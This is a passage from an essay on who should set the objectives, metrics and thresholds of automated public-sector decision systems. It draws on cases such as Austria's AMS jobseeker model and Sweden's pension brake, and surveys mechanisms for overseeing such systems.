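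The law professor Danielle Citron described this process in *Technological Due Process* (2008). American agencies must usually publish a draft of a binding rule and invite comments before adopting it. Programmers who translate benefit rules into code face no such requirement, although a mistranslated rule affects claimants just as a real one would. Citron's main example was Colorado's benefits software, into which programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules between 2004 and 2007. One denied Medicaid to patients with breast or cervical cancer based on income and asset limits that no law authorised and the agency had not decided to impose.

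Citron wanted agencies to test such systems rigorously, and not to automate a policy that had never been through public rule-making. Testing would catch code that contradicts the law. It helps less when the law doesn't address a question, because then there is no correct rule to test the code against.

In a later article, *The Automated Administrative State* (2021), Ryan Calo and Citron ask whether automation undermines the reasons for giving agencies power. As Stone and Mittelstadt summarise the argument, legislatures delegate because officials have expertise and work efficiently, but officials who don't understand their own software can hardly claim expertise, and frequent errors weaken the claim to efficiency. On Stone and Mittelstadt's view, neither quality entitles anyone to hold power, but a legislature can make either one a condition of granting it. For example, if a legislature lets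 an agency decide how much home care people get because the agency's nurses understand disability, the agency arguably breaks that condition when it adopts a formula that none of its nurses can explain.

Until 2016, nurses in Arkansas used their own judgement to set the weekly hours of home care for disabled people. The state then replaced that judgement with an algorithm that sorted people into groups by their answers to a questionnaire and gave each group a fixed number of hours. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, went from 56 hours a week to 32. A lawsuit by clients revealed that the software company had installed a version that ignored diabetes, and that the code handled cerebral palsy incorrectly. In 2018 a state judge stopped the system because officials had not given the public proper notice of the change.

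### Authority on paper and control in practice

The Arkansas department had the legal authority to set the hours, but the people who wrote and installed the formula partly controlled them in practice, since they could change someone's hours without the department noticing.

The rent-allowance agency in the invented country has the same problem. Its modeller first trains the software to predict overpayments above 500 euros. A year later she lowers the figure to 300, because the old files contain 3,000 overpayments above 500 euros but 5,400 above 300, and a model usually learns better from more examples. The agency still has staff for 6,000 reviews, so the operations manager adjusts the threshold for review to keep the number of letters the same. But more of the letters now go to tenants whose working hours vary slightly from month to month, and fewer go to tenants with one large undeclared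 income.

The minister could reverse this with a single instruction if he knew about it, but his monthly report still shows 6,000 reviews. The modeller hasn't hidden anything. She regards the change as a technical improvement, and by her own measure, the model's accuracy, it may well be one.

Vendors can gain influence too, as Northpointe did over American pretrial detention. A contract can require the vendor to report every change to the target variable or the threshold, which would give the minister back some control if someone in the department can interpret the reports.

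### Austria: 90 days of work

Austria's public employment service, the AMS, carries out the federal government's labour-market policy. *Ro 2021/04/0010-11*, a 2023 judgment of Austria's highest administrative court (the Verwaltungsgerichtshof), sets out the goals parliament gave the AMS. It must match workers with jobs as fully, economically and sustainably as possible, and offer suitable support to groups at particular risk of unemployment. Those goals don't specify how many days of work count as a success.

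The AMS began developing a model in 2016 that needed such a number. Jürgen Holl, Günter Kernbeiß and Michael Wagner-Pinter, of the research firm Synthesis, built it and published a description in 2018. For each jobseeker it estimated two probabilities:

- a short-term chance of at least 90 days of unsubsidised work within seven months
- a long-term chance of at least 180 days of such work within two years

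A short-term chance above 66 per cent put a person in the "high" group, a long-term chance below 25 per cent put them in the "low" group, and everyone else was "medium". *On the Impact of Explanations on Understanding of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023) reports that the high group would get fewer support measures, the medium group the regular ones, and the low group a referral to another facility. The AMS meant to spend the most on the medium group, according to VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm*.

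The model used age, sex, citizenship, education, health, occupation, work history and the local labour market. It also used care duties, but *Information That Matters* (2024) shows that these counted only for women. It ignored motivation, debt, addiction and housing. Holl and his colleagues published the weights for one version of the short-term forecast, which include these:

| Characteristic | Effect on the score |
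|---|---|
| Woman | −0.14 |
| Woman with care duties | a further −0.15 |
| Aged 30 to 49 | −0.13 |
| Aged 50 or over | −0.70 |
| Health impairment | −0.67 |
| Completed apprenticeship | +0.28 |

The software added up the weights to get a score s and turned it into a probability with the formula

1 ÷ (1 + e^−s).

Suppose a man's record gives him a score of 0.90. His short-term chance is 71 per cent, which puts him in the high group. A woman with the same record and a small child scores 0.90 − 0.14 − 0.15 = 0.61. Her chance is 65 per cent, which puts her in the medium group.

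Many Austrians were outraged that the software deducted points for being a woman, but this woman would have been offered more help than the man. *On the Impact of Explanations on Understanding of Algorithmic Decision-Making* notes that the biases would in theory bring more support to people at a disadvantage in the labour market. This is true near the upper line, but the effect can reverse near the lower one. The long-term forecast had its own weights, and if they also counted against women, they would have moved some women from the best-funded group to the one that the AMS referred elsewhere.

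The deductions came from data on how Austrian employers and workers had behaved, but the agency and its consultants chose the 66 and 25 per cent lines and defined success as 90 days of work. As Wang and colleagues pointed out, the model predicted who would find work, not whom the help would benefit, so even a perfect forecast would not have shown where to draw the lines.

### Five years in court

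The AMS planned to make its advisers use the model from January 2021. In August 2020 the Austrian data protection authority banned it from doing so without a proper legal basis. The authority argued that the employment statute described the agency's goals and tasks only in general terms and did not authorise profiling. It also thought decisions might in effect be based on the score alone. The General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's main privacy law, generally forbids decisions based solely on automated processing if they significantly affect someone.

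A federal court lifted the ban that December, reasoning that an adviser would always make the final decision. Three years later, in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that sells credit scores to banks, the European Court of Justice held that a score can itself be an automated decision if the bank relies on it heavily. Two weeks after that, Austria's Verwaltungsgerichtshof applied the same test and overturned the federal court's ruling. An adviser's formal right to decide was not enough to justify lifting the ban if the score largely determined the jobseeker's group, and the lower court had not established whether it did.

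On 1 September 2025 the lower court sided with the AMS again. Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) reports that the court found advisers kept full authority to decide and could use additional information to override the model. The data protection authority could still attempt an extraordinary appeal. Eurofound writes that the ruling supports the tool's continued use, but the head of the AMS said that the ban had forced the agency to delete nearly everything, at a loss of about 2.5 million euros, and that it would not revive the project.

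Throughout the dispute, the courts examined who could process which data and how much the adviser could decide. They did not need to consider whether 90 days of work was a sensible target or 25 per cent a fair cutoff.

Austrian law requires an explicit statute before an authority using the state's coercive powers may interfere with someone's data. In a part of the 2023 judgment that got less attention, the judges held that this rule did not apply to the AMS model, because advising jobseekers is a service and nobody has a legal right to a particular training course. Under this reasoning, parliament has to say less about a decision when the person affected has a weaker claim. But a jobseeker who has no right to a course depends entirely on the agency's judgement, which gives her more reason to want the criteria in a statute.

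### Poland: three profiles and a clerk

Poland's courts took a stricter view of a similar system. In 2014 parliament required job centres to sort every unemployed person into one of three profiles. People in profile I needed little more than job offers. Those in profile II could get training, subsidies and most other help. Profile III was for people who would find it hardest to get work, and job centres could offer them only a narrow range of programmes.

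A clerk asked each jobseeker up to 24 questions, and software used the answers to score how far they were from the labour market and how ready they were to work. Parliament had named the profiles, but a ministerial regulation set the rules for assigning jobseekers to them. The ministry did not publish how many points each answer earned.

Clerks were allowed to change the result. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish civil liberties group, reported that they did so in 0.58 per cent of cases, or about one in 170. That figure alone doesn't prove that clerks deferred to the software, since a clerk who agreed with every result would also never change one. But Panoptykon found other reasons for their restraint, including lack of time and fear of having to justify a change to a superior. (What makes an override work in practice is a question about oversight.)

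In a case brought by Poland's human rights commissioner, the Constitutional Tribunal ruled in June 2018 that parliament had to specify in the statute which data job centres could use for profiling, rather than leave this to a minister. Parliament could still have kept profiling by voting the criteria into law, but the government dropped the system in 2019.

Advisers at the Austrian AMS never had to use the model in their daily work, so nobody could count how often they would have overruled it. If they had overruled it as rarely as the Polish clerks did, the model would have decided the outcome of nearly every interview, even though the advisers formally kept full authority.

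### Amsterdam: a careful attempt

Officials in Amsterdam knew about such failures, and about the childcare allowance affair, when they built Smart Check. The model was meant to pick out the welfare applications that needed investigation, so that the city would investigate fewer honest applicants. MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw reconstructed the project in 2025.

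The city did most of what critics of such systems recommend. Its team trained the model on past investigations, left out sex and nationality, and chose a type of model whose workings people can inspect. When tests showed that the model wrongly flagged people without Dutch nationality more often than others, the team adjusted the training data until the gap shrank. The city also hired outside advisers and consulted the Participation Council, an advisory body that includes welfare recipients and their advocates.

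The council opposed the project. Its members were less concerned about any particular test of bias than about using software to treat people who ask for help as possible cheats. The city still piloted the model in 2023 on about 1,600 real applications. In the pilot, the model wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often, a different bias from the one the team had removed. It also flagged more people than caseworkers did and was no better at finding the applications that deserved investigation. The city ended the project later that year.

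The city deserves some credit for running a trial, measuring the results and stopping when they were poor, which Australia's government took years to do with Robodebt. But it ended Smart Check because of those results, not because the council objected. If the pilot had reduced the number of investigations and shown no bias, the council would have had the same complaint but no power to act on it. The city had chosen the objective before it asked claimants for their opinion of it.

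### Himmelreich's five objections

Someone who finds this unsatisfactory may conclude that the council should have had a vote. In *Against “Democratizing AI”*, the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich (2022) gives five reasons to oppose proposals of this kind, which call for more people to take part in more decisions about artificial intelligence.

Himmelreich argues that calls for public participation in AI rest on weak grounds, because nothing about AI creates a new need for democratic approval. *Beyond Participatory AI* (Maas and Moreno Inglés, 2024) sets out his reasoning. Participation takes time and money and may produce worse decisions, so it needs a justification. Coercion, a pervasive effect on people's lives, or their involvement in a shared system of cooperation could provide one. He thinks AI adds none of these, since a benefits agency that uses software was already coercing people,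 and its pervasive effects come from the society around it.

Himmelreich next objects that wider participation would be redundant, since parliaments, courts and regulators already exist. His third objection is that it would use up resources in a way that creates injustices. A tenant with two jobs and a sick child can't attend six evening meetings about a threshold, so the tenants who do attend may be the ones who need the allowance least. Fourth, he argues that participation is morally short-sighted, because the public has blind spots and can create new moral problems. Finally, he holds that democracy is the wrong remedy for the injustices that prompt these calls. Parliament's vote against the 5,000 households illustrates his point, because giving everybody a say did not protect the people the majority chose to harm.

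He does not oppose democratic control as such. He would make administrative bodies more democratic instead of adding a new layer of participation.

### Replies from his critics

Stone and Mittelstadt think that a contractor's new share in the state's power does need authorisation, but they endorse his suggestion of using existing legislatures and regulators, so they disagree with him less than it seems.

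Maas and Moreno Inglés answer that AI does coerce people, in the sense that nobody in a modern society can avoid it. They add that its effects can't be separated from those of society, since designers build values into a system when they decide, for example, what counts as fair. The first reply seems too broad, because nobody can avoid roads or electricity either, and we don't usually say that these coerce us. The second reply is better, and the Austrian model supports it. Employers' behaviour explains why women scored lower, but spending most on the middle group would have been the agency's own decision.

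For public benefits, the argument about coercion hardly matters, because everybody agrees that the state is exercising power. Himmelreich's claim of redundancy matters most. He is right that democratic institutions already exist, but in these cases they seldom examined the metric. Austria's parliament never considered the 66 per cent threshold. Poland's parliament left the criteria to a minister, and a tribunal intervened four years later. Himmelreich's own proposal to make agencies more democratic would solve much of the problem if it means that elected members see such numbers before they take effect.

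Other critics start from how officials and claimants should treat one another. In *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*, Wielinga and Buijsman (2024) argue that if participation is only a way to get better results, officials may drop it whenever they find a more effective method. They think people whose lives a system shapes should have a say in it because that is how equals treat each other. They draw on the philosopher Iris Marion Young, who counted domination among the main forms of injustice, to argue that people should help govern whatever sets the conditions of their actions.

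Wielinga and Buijsman cite research showing that people accept unwelcome outcomes more readily when somebody has listened to them. In one experiment, groups used an algorithm to divide goods among themselves. Explaining how the algorithm worked did not make people think it fairer, but letting them discuss and change the result did, even though 80 per cent of the groups changed nothing. Wielinga and Buijsman take this as evidence that people value being heard, though they admit that participants may have discovered that the algorithm's division was already the best one.

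An official could also draw the cynical lesson from this experiment that holding a meeting about a decision can make it more acceptable. Maas and Moreno Inglés take that danger seriously, and they use a scale that the American planner Sherry Arnstein published in 1969. On it, participation rises from manipulation, through consultation that officials are free to ignore, to real power over the decision. They think that only the top of the scale gives people what participation promises, and that it would have to include the power to refuse a system altogether. Amsterdam's council was in the middle, because officials consulted its members but made the decision themselves.

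In *Don’t Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) respond to the sceptics more generally. They identify eight arguments against democratising AI that look plausible but, they contend, rest on misconceptions. They grant that people still disagree about what the phrase means and that the idea may have real drawbacks, so their conclusion is modest. Even if an objection fails, whether a claimants' council should set thresholds remains an open question.

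### Kasy on who controls the objective

In *The Means of Prediction* (2025), the economist Maximilian Kasy describes AI systems as machines for maximising some measurable goal. He argues that the most important question is who chooses that goal, and that much of the debate about AI overlooks it. He sees the important conflicts as between people, not between people and machines. Those who control the data, computing power, expertise and energy that AI requires can choose goals that suit them, and everybody else has to live with the results. He wants the people these systems affect to share control over the goals.

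Smart Check supports Kasy's argument. The team spent months on the model's fairness, but even a perfectly fair version would have pursued a goal that the claimants' own council rejected. Yet control of the objective can matter very little without control of the metric. Britain says it aims to pay people correctly, but its review programme mainly counts savings. The resources that Kasy lists also matter differently for a public agency, which has the data because claimants must supply it, but often lacks staff who can tell that a vendor has changed the target.

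His proposal doesn't say which of the affected people should share control. Taxpayers pay for the rent allowance, tenants receive it, and landlords eventually collect most of it, so each group would choose a different metric.

### Comparing the candidates

The table compares five possible metric-setters for a system like the rent-allowance reviews.

| | Knowledge | Accountability | Conflict of interest |
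|---|---|---|---|
| Legislature | Weak on data, good on competing goals | Voters can remove members | May want quick savings or a headline |
| Minister | Can draw on the whole department | Answers to parliament | Severe, because the metric judges his own work |
| Independent body | Strong on measurement | Weak, since voters can't remove it | Small, unless it depends on the minister for money |
| Citizens' panel chosen by lot | Depends on the briefing | Almost none once it disbands | Small, though the organisers may have one |
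| Affected people | Best on what errors cost them | Weak, unless they elect delegates | Large, because they gain from lenient reviews |

The minister knows the most about how the system runs, but he is the worst person to choose the metric because, even if he is honest, he will tend to pick one on which he does well.

Claimants, by contrast, are better suited to giving evidence about the harm of a needless review than to setting its value. They know that harm better than anyone, and the formula for the review threshold depends on it. In the earlier example, with 1,000 euros for a corrected error and 100 for a review, ignoring the harm put the threshold at 10 per cent. If claimants could set the harm themselves and chose 10,000 euros, the threshold would be 10,100 ÷ 11,000, or 92 per cent, and reviews would practically stop.

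Some people hope that a large electorate will make up for what its members don't know, an idea that rests on Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about majority votes. If 101 people vote independently and each has a 55 per cent chance of being right, the majority is right about 84 per cent of the time. With 1,001 voters, it is almost always right. But if each voter has only a 45 per cent chance, a majority of the 1,001 is almost always wrong. Non-claimants misjudged what claimants want and tended to err in the same direction, so adding voters could make a wrong result more likely on that question. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, add that the theorem could also apply to a panel of experts and that it assumes a right answer exists.

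Steingrüber and Baum suspect that neither experts nor the public alone can set the norms for AI systems in general well. They divide the task into three parts that different people can do: finding the relevant reasons, judging how strong each one is, and combining them into a verdict.

For the rent allowance, claimants would help list the harms, such as a fortnight of worry or a missed payment, and a survey of people the agency had cleared would estimate them. An independent statistics office would check whether the proposed metric captures those harms and publish the results for each group. Parliament would then decide how many needless reviews are as bad as one missed overpayment. Parliament is the only body considered here that voters can remove and that must also find the money, so it has reason to listen to both tenants and taxpayers.

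A weakness of this arrangement is that members of parliament may vote for whatever ratio the minister proposes, but they would at least be voting on a number that a tenant can understand. The ratio takes up one line in a statute. The modeller could still choose her algorithm, data and software herself, but she would have to ask parliament before changing the ratio between one year's letters and the next.

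## Economic rules that apply themselves

Several legislatures have put such numbers into law, in rules that change pensions, doctors' fees or a whole budget without a new vote. These rules satisfy premise 2 of the minister's argument better than any fraud model does, because legislators voted on the formula. Some are decades old, so there is a record of what legislators did when they disliked the result.

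### Why politicians give up a vote

Weaver (1988), in *Automatic Government*, studied the spread of indexation, the automatic adjustment of payments for inflation, in the United States. By then it covered programmes that made up more than a third of the federal budget. This was puzzling because politicians can take credit for voting to raise pensions before an election, and indexation usually makes such votes unnecessary. Weaver looked at six areas, including food stamps, the minimum wage and the pay of members of Congress, and concluded that politicians often care more about avoiding blame than about earning credit. For example, opponents can campaign against members of Congress who vote to raise their own pay, but members can avoid that vote if an existing formula raises their pay automatically.

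Brookings (2016) offers a more flattering explanation, that politicians use "policy commitment devices" to protect long-term goals from more immediate demands. It notes that in a democracy such devices can't bind permanently.

Members of parliament may adopt a pension formula to avoid blame for cuts. Once pensioners blame them for a cut that parliament could have stopped, the same wish to avoid blame gives them a reason to suspend the formula.

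### Sweden's pension brake

Swedish workers pay 16 per cent of their pensionable income into the main public pension. The state credits this to personal accounts but uses most of the money to pay current pensioners. Accounts and pensions normally grow in line with average income. But if the number of workers falls, contributions grow more slowly than average income, so the state's pension commitments grow faster than the money coming in. Parliament wanted to keep the contribution rate fixed, so in 2001 it adopted an automatic brake. *Financial and Inter-generational Balance* (Settergren, 2003), by the economist responsible for developing the brake, describes its aims.

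The brake depends on one number:

balance ratio = (value of future contributions + buffer fund) ÷ pensions owed.

The pensions agency values future contributions by multiplying a year's contributions by the average time between paying a krona in and getting it back as pension, which was about 32 years in 2008. The buffer fund holds shares and bonds. If the ratio of the system's assets to its liabilities falls below 1, the system owes more than it has, and under the original rule the agency multiplied the income index by that ratio.

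Suppose average income rises by 3 per cent and the ratio is 0.98. Accounts then grow by a factor of

1.03 × 0.98 = 1.0094,

or about 0.9 per cent. Pensioners do worse, because Sweden sets the first pension higher by assuming future growth of 1.6 per cent a year, then takes this advance back by dividing each later increase by 1.016. A pension of 15,000 kronor a month would normally rise to about 15,207. With the brake on, it falls to about 14,903.

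If the ratio later rises above 1, accounts and pensions grow faster than average income until they have caught up. Pensioners don't get back the money they missed in the meantime, and some will have died before their pensions catch up.

The ratio fell below 1 for the first time at the end of 2008, after the financial crisis had wiped out part of the buffer fund. The cut was due in 2010, the year of a general election. In 2009 parliament changed the calculation so that it used the fund's average value over three years instead of its value on 31 December. Boado-Penas, Naka and Settergren, in *Last lessons learned from the Swedish public pension system*, give the figures, in billions of kronor (the three-year average is derived from their accounts):

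| | Original rule | Amended rule |
|---|---|---|
| Value of future contributions | 6,477 | 6,477 |
| Buffer fund | 707 | about 821 |
| Pensions owed | 7,428 | 7,428 |
| Balance ratio | 0.9672 | 0.9826 |
| Reduction in indexation | 3.28% | 1.74% |

The amendment almost halved the reduction without adding money to the fund. Pensions still fell by about 3 per cent in 2010, but they would have fallen by about 4.5 per cent under the original rule. According to the Swedish Pensions Agency's *Orange Report*, the 2010 fall was the first ever in cash terms.

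The agency's predecessor had objected to the amendment. It wanted to spread out the effect of any deficit on pensions, whatever the cause, but parliament had smoothed only the swings in the fund. Parliament also cut taxes on pensions, and Boado-Penas and colleagues report that the cuts more or less fully offset pensioners' losses. The tax cuts moved the cost to the state budget, which the pension reform had aimed to protect.

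In 2015 parliament changed the rule again, and the brake now makes only a third of the necessary correction each year. With 3 per cent growth and a ratio of 0.98, accounts would grow by about 2.3 per cent instead of 0.9. The pension of 15,000 kronor would rise slightly, but the deficit would take longer to close.

### An accelerator for good years

Sweden had no matching rule for large surpluses until 2026. By then the ratio had risen from 1.0347 for 2019 to 1.1695. The agency attributes the rise to higher pension ages, growth in the buffer fund and more contributors (Pensionsmyndigheten, 2026). Parliament adopted an "accelerator" that pays out a third of any surplus above a ratio of 1.15.

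The Swedish government's *Utdelning av överskott i inkomstpensionssystemet* (2026) notes that a 2004 inquiry proposed a threshold of 1.10. Dagens PS's *Pensionen höjs 2027* reports that the ratio for 2027, the first year of the new rule, is 1.1472, which is below the adopted threshold, so nobody gets anything extra. With a threshold of 1.10 and the same one-third share, pensions would have risen by about another 1.6 per cent.

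European Pensions' *Swedish government submits surplus sharing bill to parliament* explains that the parties chose the higher threshold on a "precautionary principle", because paying out a surplus today makes a later cut more likely. All eight parties in parliament agreed on 1.15. Their agreement makes the rule more durable, but it also leaves pensioners who prefer 1.10 without a party in parliament that supports it.

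### Gramm-Rudman-Hollings and the question of who cuts

In December 1985 the United States adopted the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act to eliminate the federal deficit. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the act set a maximum deficit for each fiscal year from 1986 to 1991, when the maximum reached zero. If the deficit was going to exceed the maximum by more than a set margin, the government had to cut spending more or less across the board.

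Somebody had to forecast the deficit before anyone could apply the rule. Suppose the maximum is 144 billion dollars and the margin is 10 billion. A forecast of 153 billion requires no cuts, but a forecast of 155 billion requires cuts of 11 billion to get back to the maximum. Two honest economists could easily differ by 2 billion dollars in their forecasts for the coming year.

The act gave the decisive role to the Comptroller General, who heads the office that audits federal spending for Congress. He reviewed estimates from the president's budget office and its counterpart in Congress, then specified the cuts that the president had to order. In July 1986 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled this arrangement unconstitutional because Congress could remove the Comptroller General, and the Constitution does not let Congress keep that power over someone who carries out the law.

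The justices therefore had to decide who could make the cuts, not whether a zero deficit was a wise objective. But the ruling also undermines the idea that the cuts were automatic, because someone still had to set the metrics for the formula Congress had voted on. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Key Deficit-Law Provision Voided*, the court pointed out that the comptroller would be exercising "his independent judgment and evaluations" when he projected revenue and specified cuts.

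Congress gave the job to the president's budget office in 1987 and moved the deadline for a balanced budget from 1991 to 1993. In 1990 it replaced the fixed deficit targets with caps on the spending it approves each year and a requirement to offset the cost of new tax cuts and benefits. The deficit for 1991 was about 269 billion dollars.

### Seventeen postponements

Medicare, the American public health insurance programme for older and disabled people, pays doctors a fee for each service. Controlling fees isn't enough to control total spending, because doctors can provide more services. *Medicare Physician Payment Updates and the Sustainable Growth Rate (SGR) System* (Hahn and Mulvey, 2012) traces the Sustainable Growth Rate formula, which Congress adopted in 1997, to the concern that they would do so. The formula set a spending target designed to keep the cost of doctors' services roughly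 constant relative to national income per person. If spending exceeded the target, later fees had to fall until Medicare had recovered the excess.

The formula penalized all doctors for their collective behavior. If one of 500,000 doctors with equal shares of the work orders $10,000 less in tests, she loses that full amount in fees. She also reduces the excess over the target by $10,000, but her share of the benefit is 2 cents. Even if the target is sensible, she has no financial reason to help meet it.

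Spending exceeded the target from 2002 onwards, and fees fell by 4.8 per cent that year. Congress overrode the later cuts. The Congressional Research Service's *The Sustainable Growth Rate (SGR) and Medicare Physician Payments* (2015) lists 17 laws that did so between 2003 and April 2014, some for only a month. In June 2010 Congress passed an override after the previous one had expired, and backdated it to the start of the month.

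Each override made the eventual cut larger. Under the original formula, Medicare would have recovered the excess in steps of no more than 7 per cent a year. From the end of 2006, however, Congress specified that once an override expired, Medicare must calculate fees as if the override had never existed. A single cut of 27.4 per cent was due in January 2012.

Official budget forecasters have to assume that current law will take effect. They therefore counted savings from cuts that Congress kept cancelling, which made repealing the formula look very expensive. The estimated cost of freezing fees for ten years was $273 billion in July 2012 but had fallen to $138 billion by February 2013, mainly because spending on doctors had grown less than expected. Congress repealed the formula in April 2015, and MedPAC's *Review of CMS's letter concerning the 2016 fee schedule for physicians* (2015) notes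 that fee increases written directly into law replaced it.

The formula may still have saved money. The increases that Congress granted from 2003 to 2014 compound to about 9 per cent, while general prices rose by more than a quarter. Doctors threatened with a 20 per cent cut may have been relieved to get a freeze. But nobody knows what Congress would have paid them without the threat.

### Tucker's conditions for delegation

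In *Unelected Power* (2018), Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, asks when a legislature may give power to officials whom voters can't remove. He says elected politicians must set the goal and make it clear enough for outsiders to monitor. Britain's inflation target is clear enough, since anyone can compare 2 per cent with the published rate. Society should also have settled on the goal, and there is little reason to delegate it unless politicians would be tempted to abandon it. The officials need tools that can achieve the goal, and they should not make major choices about values or about who gains and who loses.

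Most of the conditions Tucker set for institutions such as central banks also apply to formulas. A formula has no discretion to abuse, but a legislature that hands it a decision still needs a clear goal and a tool that works.

Sweden's brake comes closest to meeting these conditions. Parliament set the goal of paying pensions from a fixed contribution rate, the agency publishes the ratio every year, and there was clearly a temptation to put off cuts. The brake divides losses between workers and pensioners, but parliament chose that division by slowing the growth of accounts and pensions alike. The Center for Retirement Research at Boston College (2011) showed that the first version let workers gain at pensioners' expense, because money they paid in while the brake was on would later grow at the faster catch-up rate without having taken the full reduction. Parliament later closed this gap.

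Even in Sweden, where the ratio was monitored, Boado-Penas and colleagues were surprised to find almost no debate about whether it was a good measure of solvency, although groups representing pensioners complained loudly about its effects. They suggest that people tend to accept a number as fact, or that the measure has worked. Settergren, a co-author, also helped design the mechanism.

Gramm-Rudman-Hollings satisfies the conditions less well. Anyone could compare the final deficit with the legal maximum, but the cuts depended on a forecast. Members of Congress had agreed on a total without agreeing on which taxes to raise or which programmes to shrink. Cutting programmes by similar percentages still made that choice, because it treated them as about equally dispensable.

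The Medicare formula had a precise target that Congress chose and outsiders could monitor. It failed because its tool, lowering everyone's fees, gave an individual doctor no reason to provide fewer services. A legislature can therefore meet Tucker's requirements for the objective and still adopt a rule that doesn't work.

### Correction or evasion

A defender of these amendments can say that democracy worked, because members approved a formula, saw what it did and changed it, as they should with any bad law. A critic will answer that the formula's whole purpose was to stop members from backing out when it became painful to follow. Weaver and Willén, in *The Swedish pension system after twenty years*, find that Sweden's reform was "not immune" to electoral pressure against visible cuts.

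The timing of an amendment doesn't show whether it is a correction, because a fault in a rule may be invisible until somebody applies it. The Swedish agency discovered only after the crisis that the income index responded too slowly to changes in earnings, which made the balance ratio swing more than anyone had expected. The 2015 reform removed the smoothing that caused the delay, so it was a correction even though pensioners had been demanding steadier pensions.

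A more revealing test is whether members keep the new rule when it works against them. In Sweden they did for several years. The three-year average raised the ratio used for 2010 but lowered it for each of the next six years, because the bad year stayed in the average and later gains entered it slowly. For 2014, the ratio was 0.9837 instead of the 0.9901 the old rule would have given, which meant a larger cut. Parliament had postponed part of the loss without cancelling it. The tax cuts are a better example of evasion, since they undid the effect on pensioners and passed the cost to taxpayers.

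Neither account fits Congress's 17 overrides very well. Members were evading a commitment, as the critic says, and the formula was a poor one, as the defender says. But each override left the formula in force and scheduled a larger cut that Congress would then have to cancel. Congress fixed the problem only when it repealed the formula. Similarly, it postponed the deficit law's targets in 1987 and adopted a better rule in 1990. The new rule limited decisions that Congress controlled instead of promising a particular deficit, which depends partly on the economy.

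If authority rests on citizens' equal influence, as Stone and Mittelstadt argue, the most recently elected parliament may undo what an earlier one fixed, even if the change is unwise. Members who voted in 2001 did have one advantage over those who voted in 2009. They didn't know when the brake would come on or who would be retired at the time, so it was harder for them to favour one generation. Their ignorance also means that the minister can't treat a vote for the formula as a vote for every cut that follows from it.

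### From formulas to learned models

A Swedish pensioner can check her increase with a pocket calculator if she knows the change in the index and the balance ratio. Members of parliament could check their amendment the same way. They knew before voting that a three-year average would reduce the cut from 3.28 to 1.74 per cent, and their opponents could attack that choice.

A model learned from data seldom has a part that legislators could change so neatly. Suppose parliament approves a model that selects households for review and later finds that too many letters go to people with irregular wages. An engineer can retrain the model, run the old and new versions on the same 10,000 past cases and report who would be treated differently. That comparison is useful and legislators could understand it, but it covers only the cases tested and may not show why the model treats two similar families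 differently.

A short scoring formula learned from data may be easier to read than the Swedish pension rules, which also behaved in ways their designers hadn't foreseen. The more important difference is how changes take effect. The Swedish formula changed only when parliament amended it, and each amendment left a public record. A contractor can retrain a model every month under the same statute, so legislators may never learn that the system they approved has been replaced.

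Some of these lessons also apply to models. Members of parliament who vote for a model will face pressure to intervene when voters dislike the results, and they will be tempted to postpone the effects without fixing the cause. But they will have fewer ways to intervene. In 2009 Sweden's parliament could find the year-end value of the buffer fund in the rule and replace it with an average. If the rule had been a model that nobody could take apart, parliament's most obvious choice would have been whether to switch it off.

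## What oversight requires

Parliament can sensibly switch off a model only if somebody tells it that the model has gone wrong. In the rent-allowance system, a caseworker who opens a tenant's file may find that the award was correct and close the review. But she cannot learn from case files, however many she reads, that the agency judges itself by money recovered and so neglects underpaid families. Because her job is to oversee single decisions, someone else has to oversee the objective and the metric and threshold that represent it.

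Demands to keep a "human in the loop" are mostly about individual decisions. An agency can assign many people to review those decisions and still pursue a goal that nobody has defended.

### What each mechanism can catch

In a human review, a caseworker checks the software's result before it takes effect and may be able to override it. If the agency notifies the tenant and gives its reasons, she can do some of the checking herself. For example, if the letter says the agency thinks she works 20 hours a week, she can reply that she works 12. An appeal takes the case to someone who was not involved in the original decision, such as a tribunal, which may also rule the method unlawful. An appeal usually comes after the payment has stopped, and it helps only people who file one.

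An audit looks across many cases, so it can find faults that are hard to spot in any one of them. In August 2025 Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman reported on the software that enforces jobseekers' obligations. According to Austaxpolicy's *Commonwealth Ombudsman finds cancellation of income support payments under Target Compliance Framework*, he found that agencies had unlawfully cancelled people's income support under one section of the social security law. His report's subtitle, "When the Law Is Changed but the System Isn't", describes a fault of this kind, since the software was treating everyone alike. In *Ombudsman uncovers adverse and systematic impacts of automation in TCF* (2025), the Ombudsman asked all agencies to keep testing such systems after launch.

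Other mechanisms are better suited to overseeing the objective. A public register lists each system with its purpose, target variable and threshold. Amsterdam and Helsinki opened such registers in 2020. If the invented agency had kept one, its modeller would have had to record that she was lowering the target from 500 euros to 300. A trial before launch compares the system with whatever it would replace, as Amsterdam did with Smart Check. An outside body can provide an independent measurement by checking a random sample of cases, including those the software did not flag. An expiry date ends the agency's permission to use the system unless parliament renews it. A suspension threshold stops the system once a measured failure passes a level fixed in advance, as when Texas pauses an essay-scoring engine whose scores diverge too far from human marks.

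| Mechanism | What it mainly oversees | Failure it can catch |
|---|---|---|
| Human review and override | Single decisions | A fact about the person that the software lacks or misreads |
| Notice and reasons | Single decisions | Wrong data that the claimant can recognise |
| Appeal | Single decisions | A wrong result or unlawful method, for people who challenge it |
| Audit | Decisions in bulk | Code that departs from the law |
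| Public register | The objective | A target or threshold that someone changed quietly |
| Trial before launch | The objective | A model no better than the process it replaces |
| Independent measurement | The objective | A metric that improves while the goal does not |
| Expiry date | The objective | A system that nobody has reconsidered |
| Suspension threshold | Decisions in bulk | A rise in errors that managers would prefer to tolerate |

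### What the law asks of human reviewers

Governments have relied mainly on the first row of that table. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) covers 41 laws, bills, guidelines and other documents on human oversight of public algorithms. Twenty, all laws or bills, restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means. Fourteen stress that officials keep the discretion to depart from the software, and ten of those concern American risk scores for criminal courts and child welfare. The other seven call for "meaningful" human input, but none defines the word precisely.

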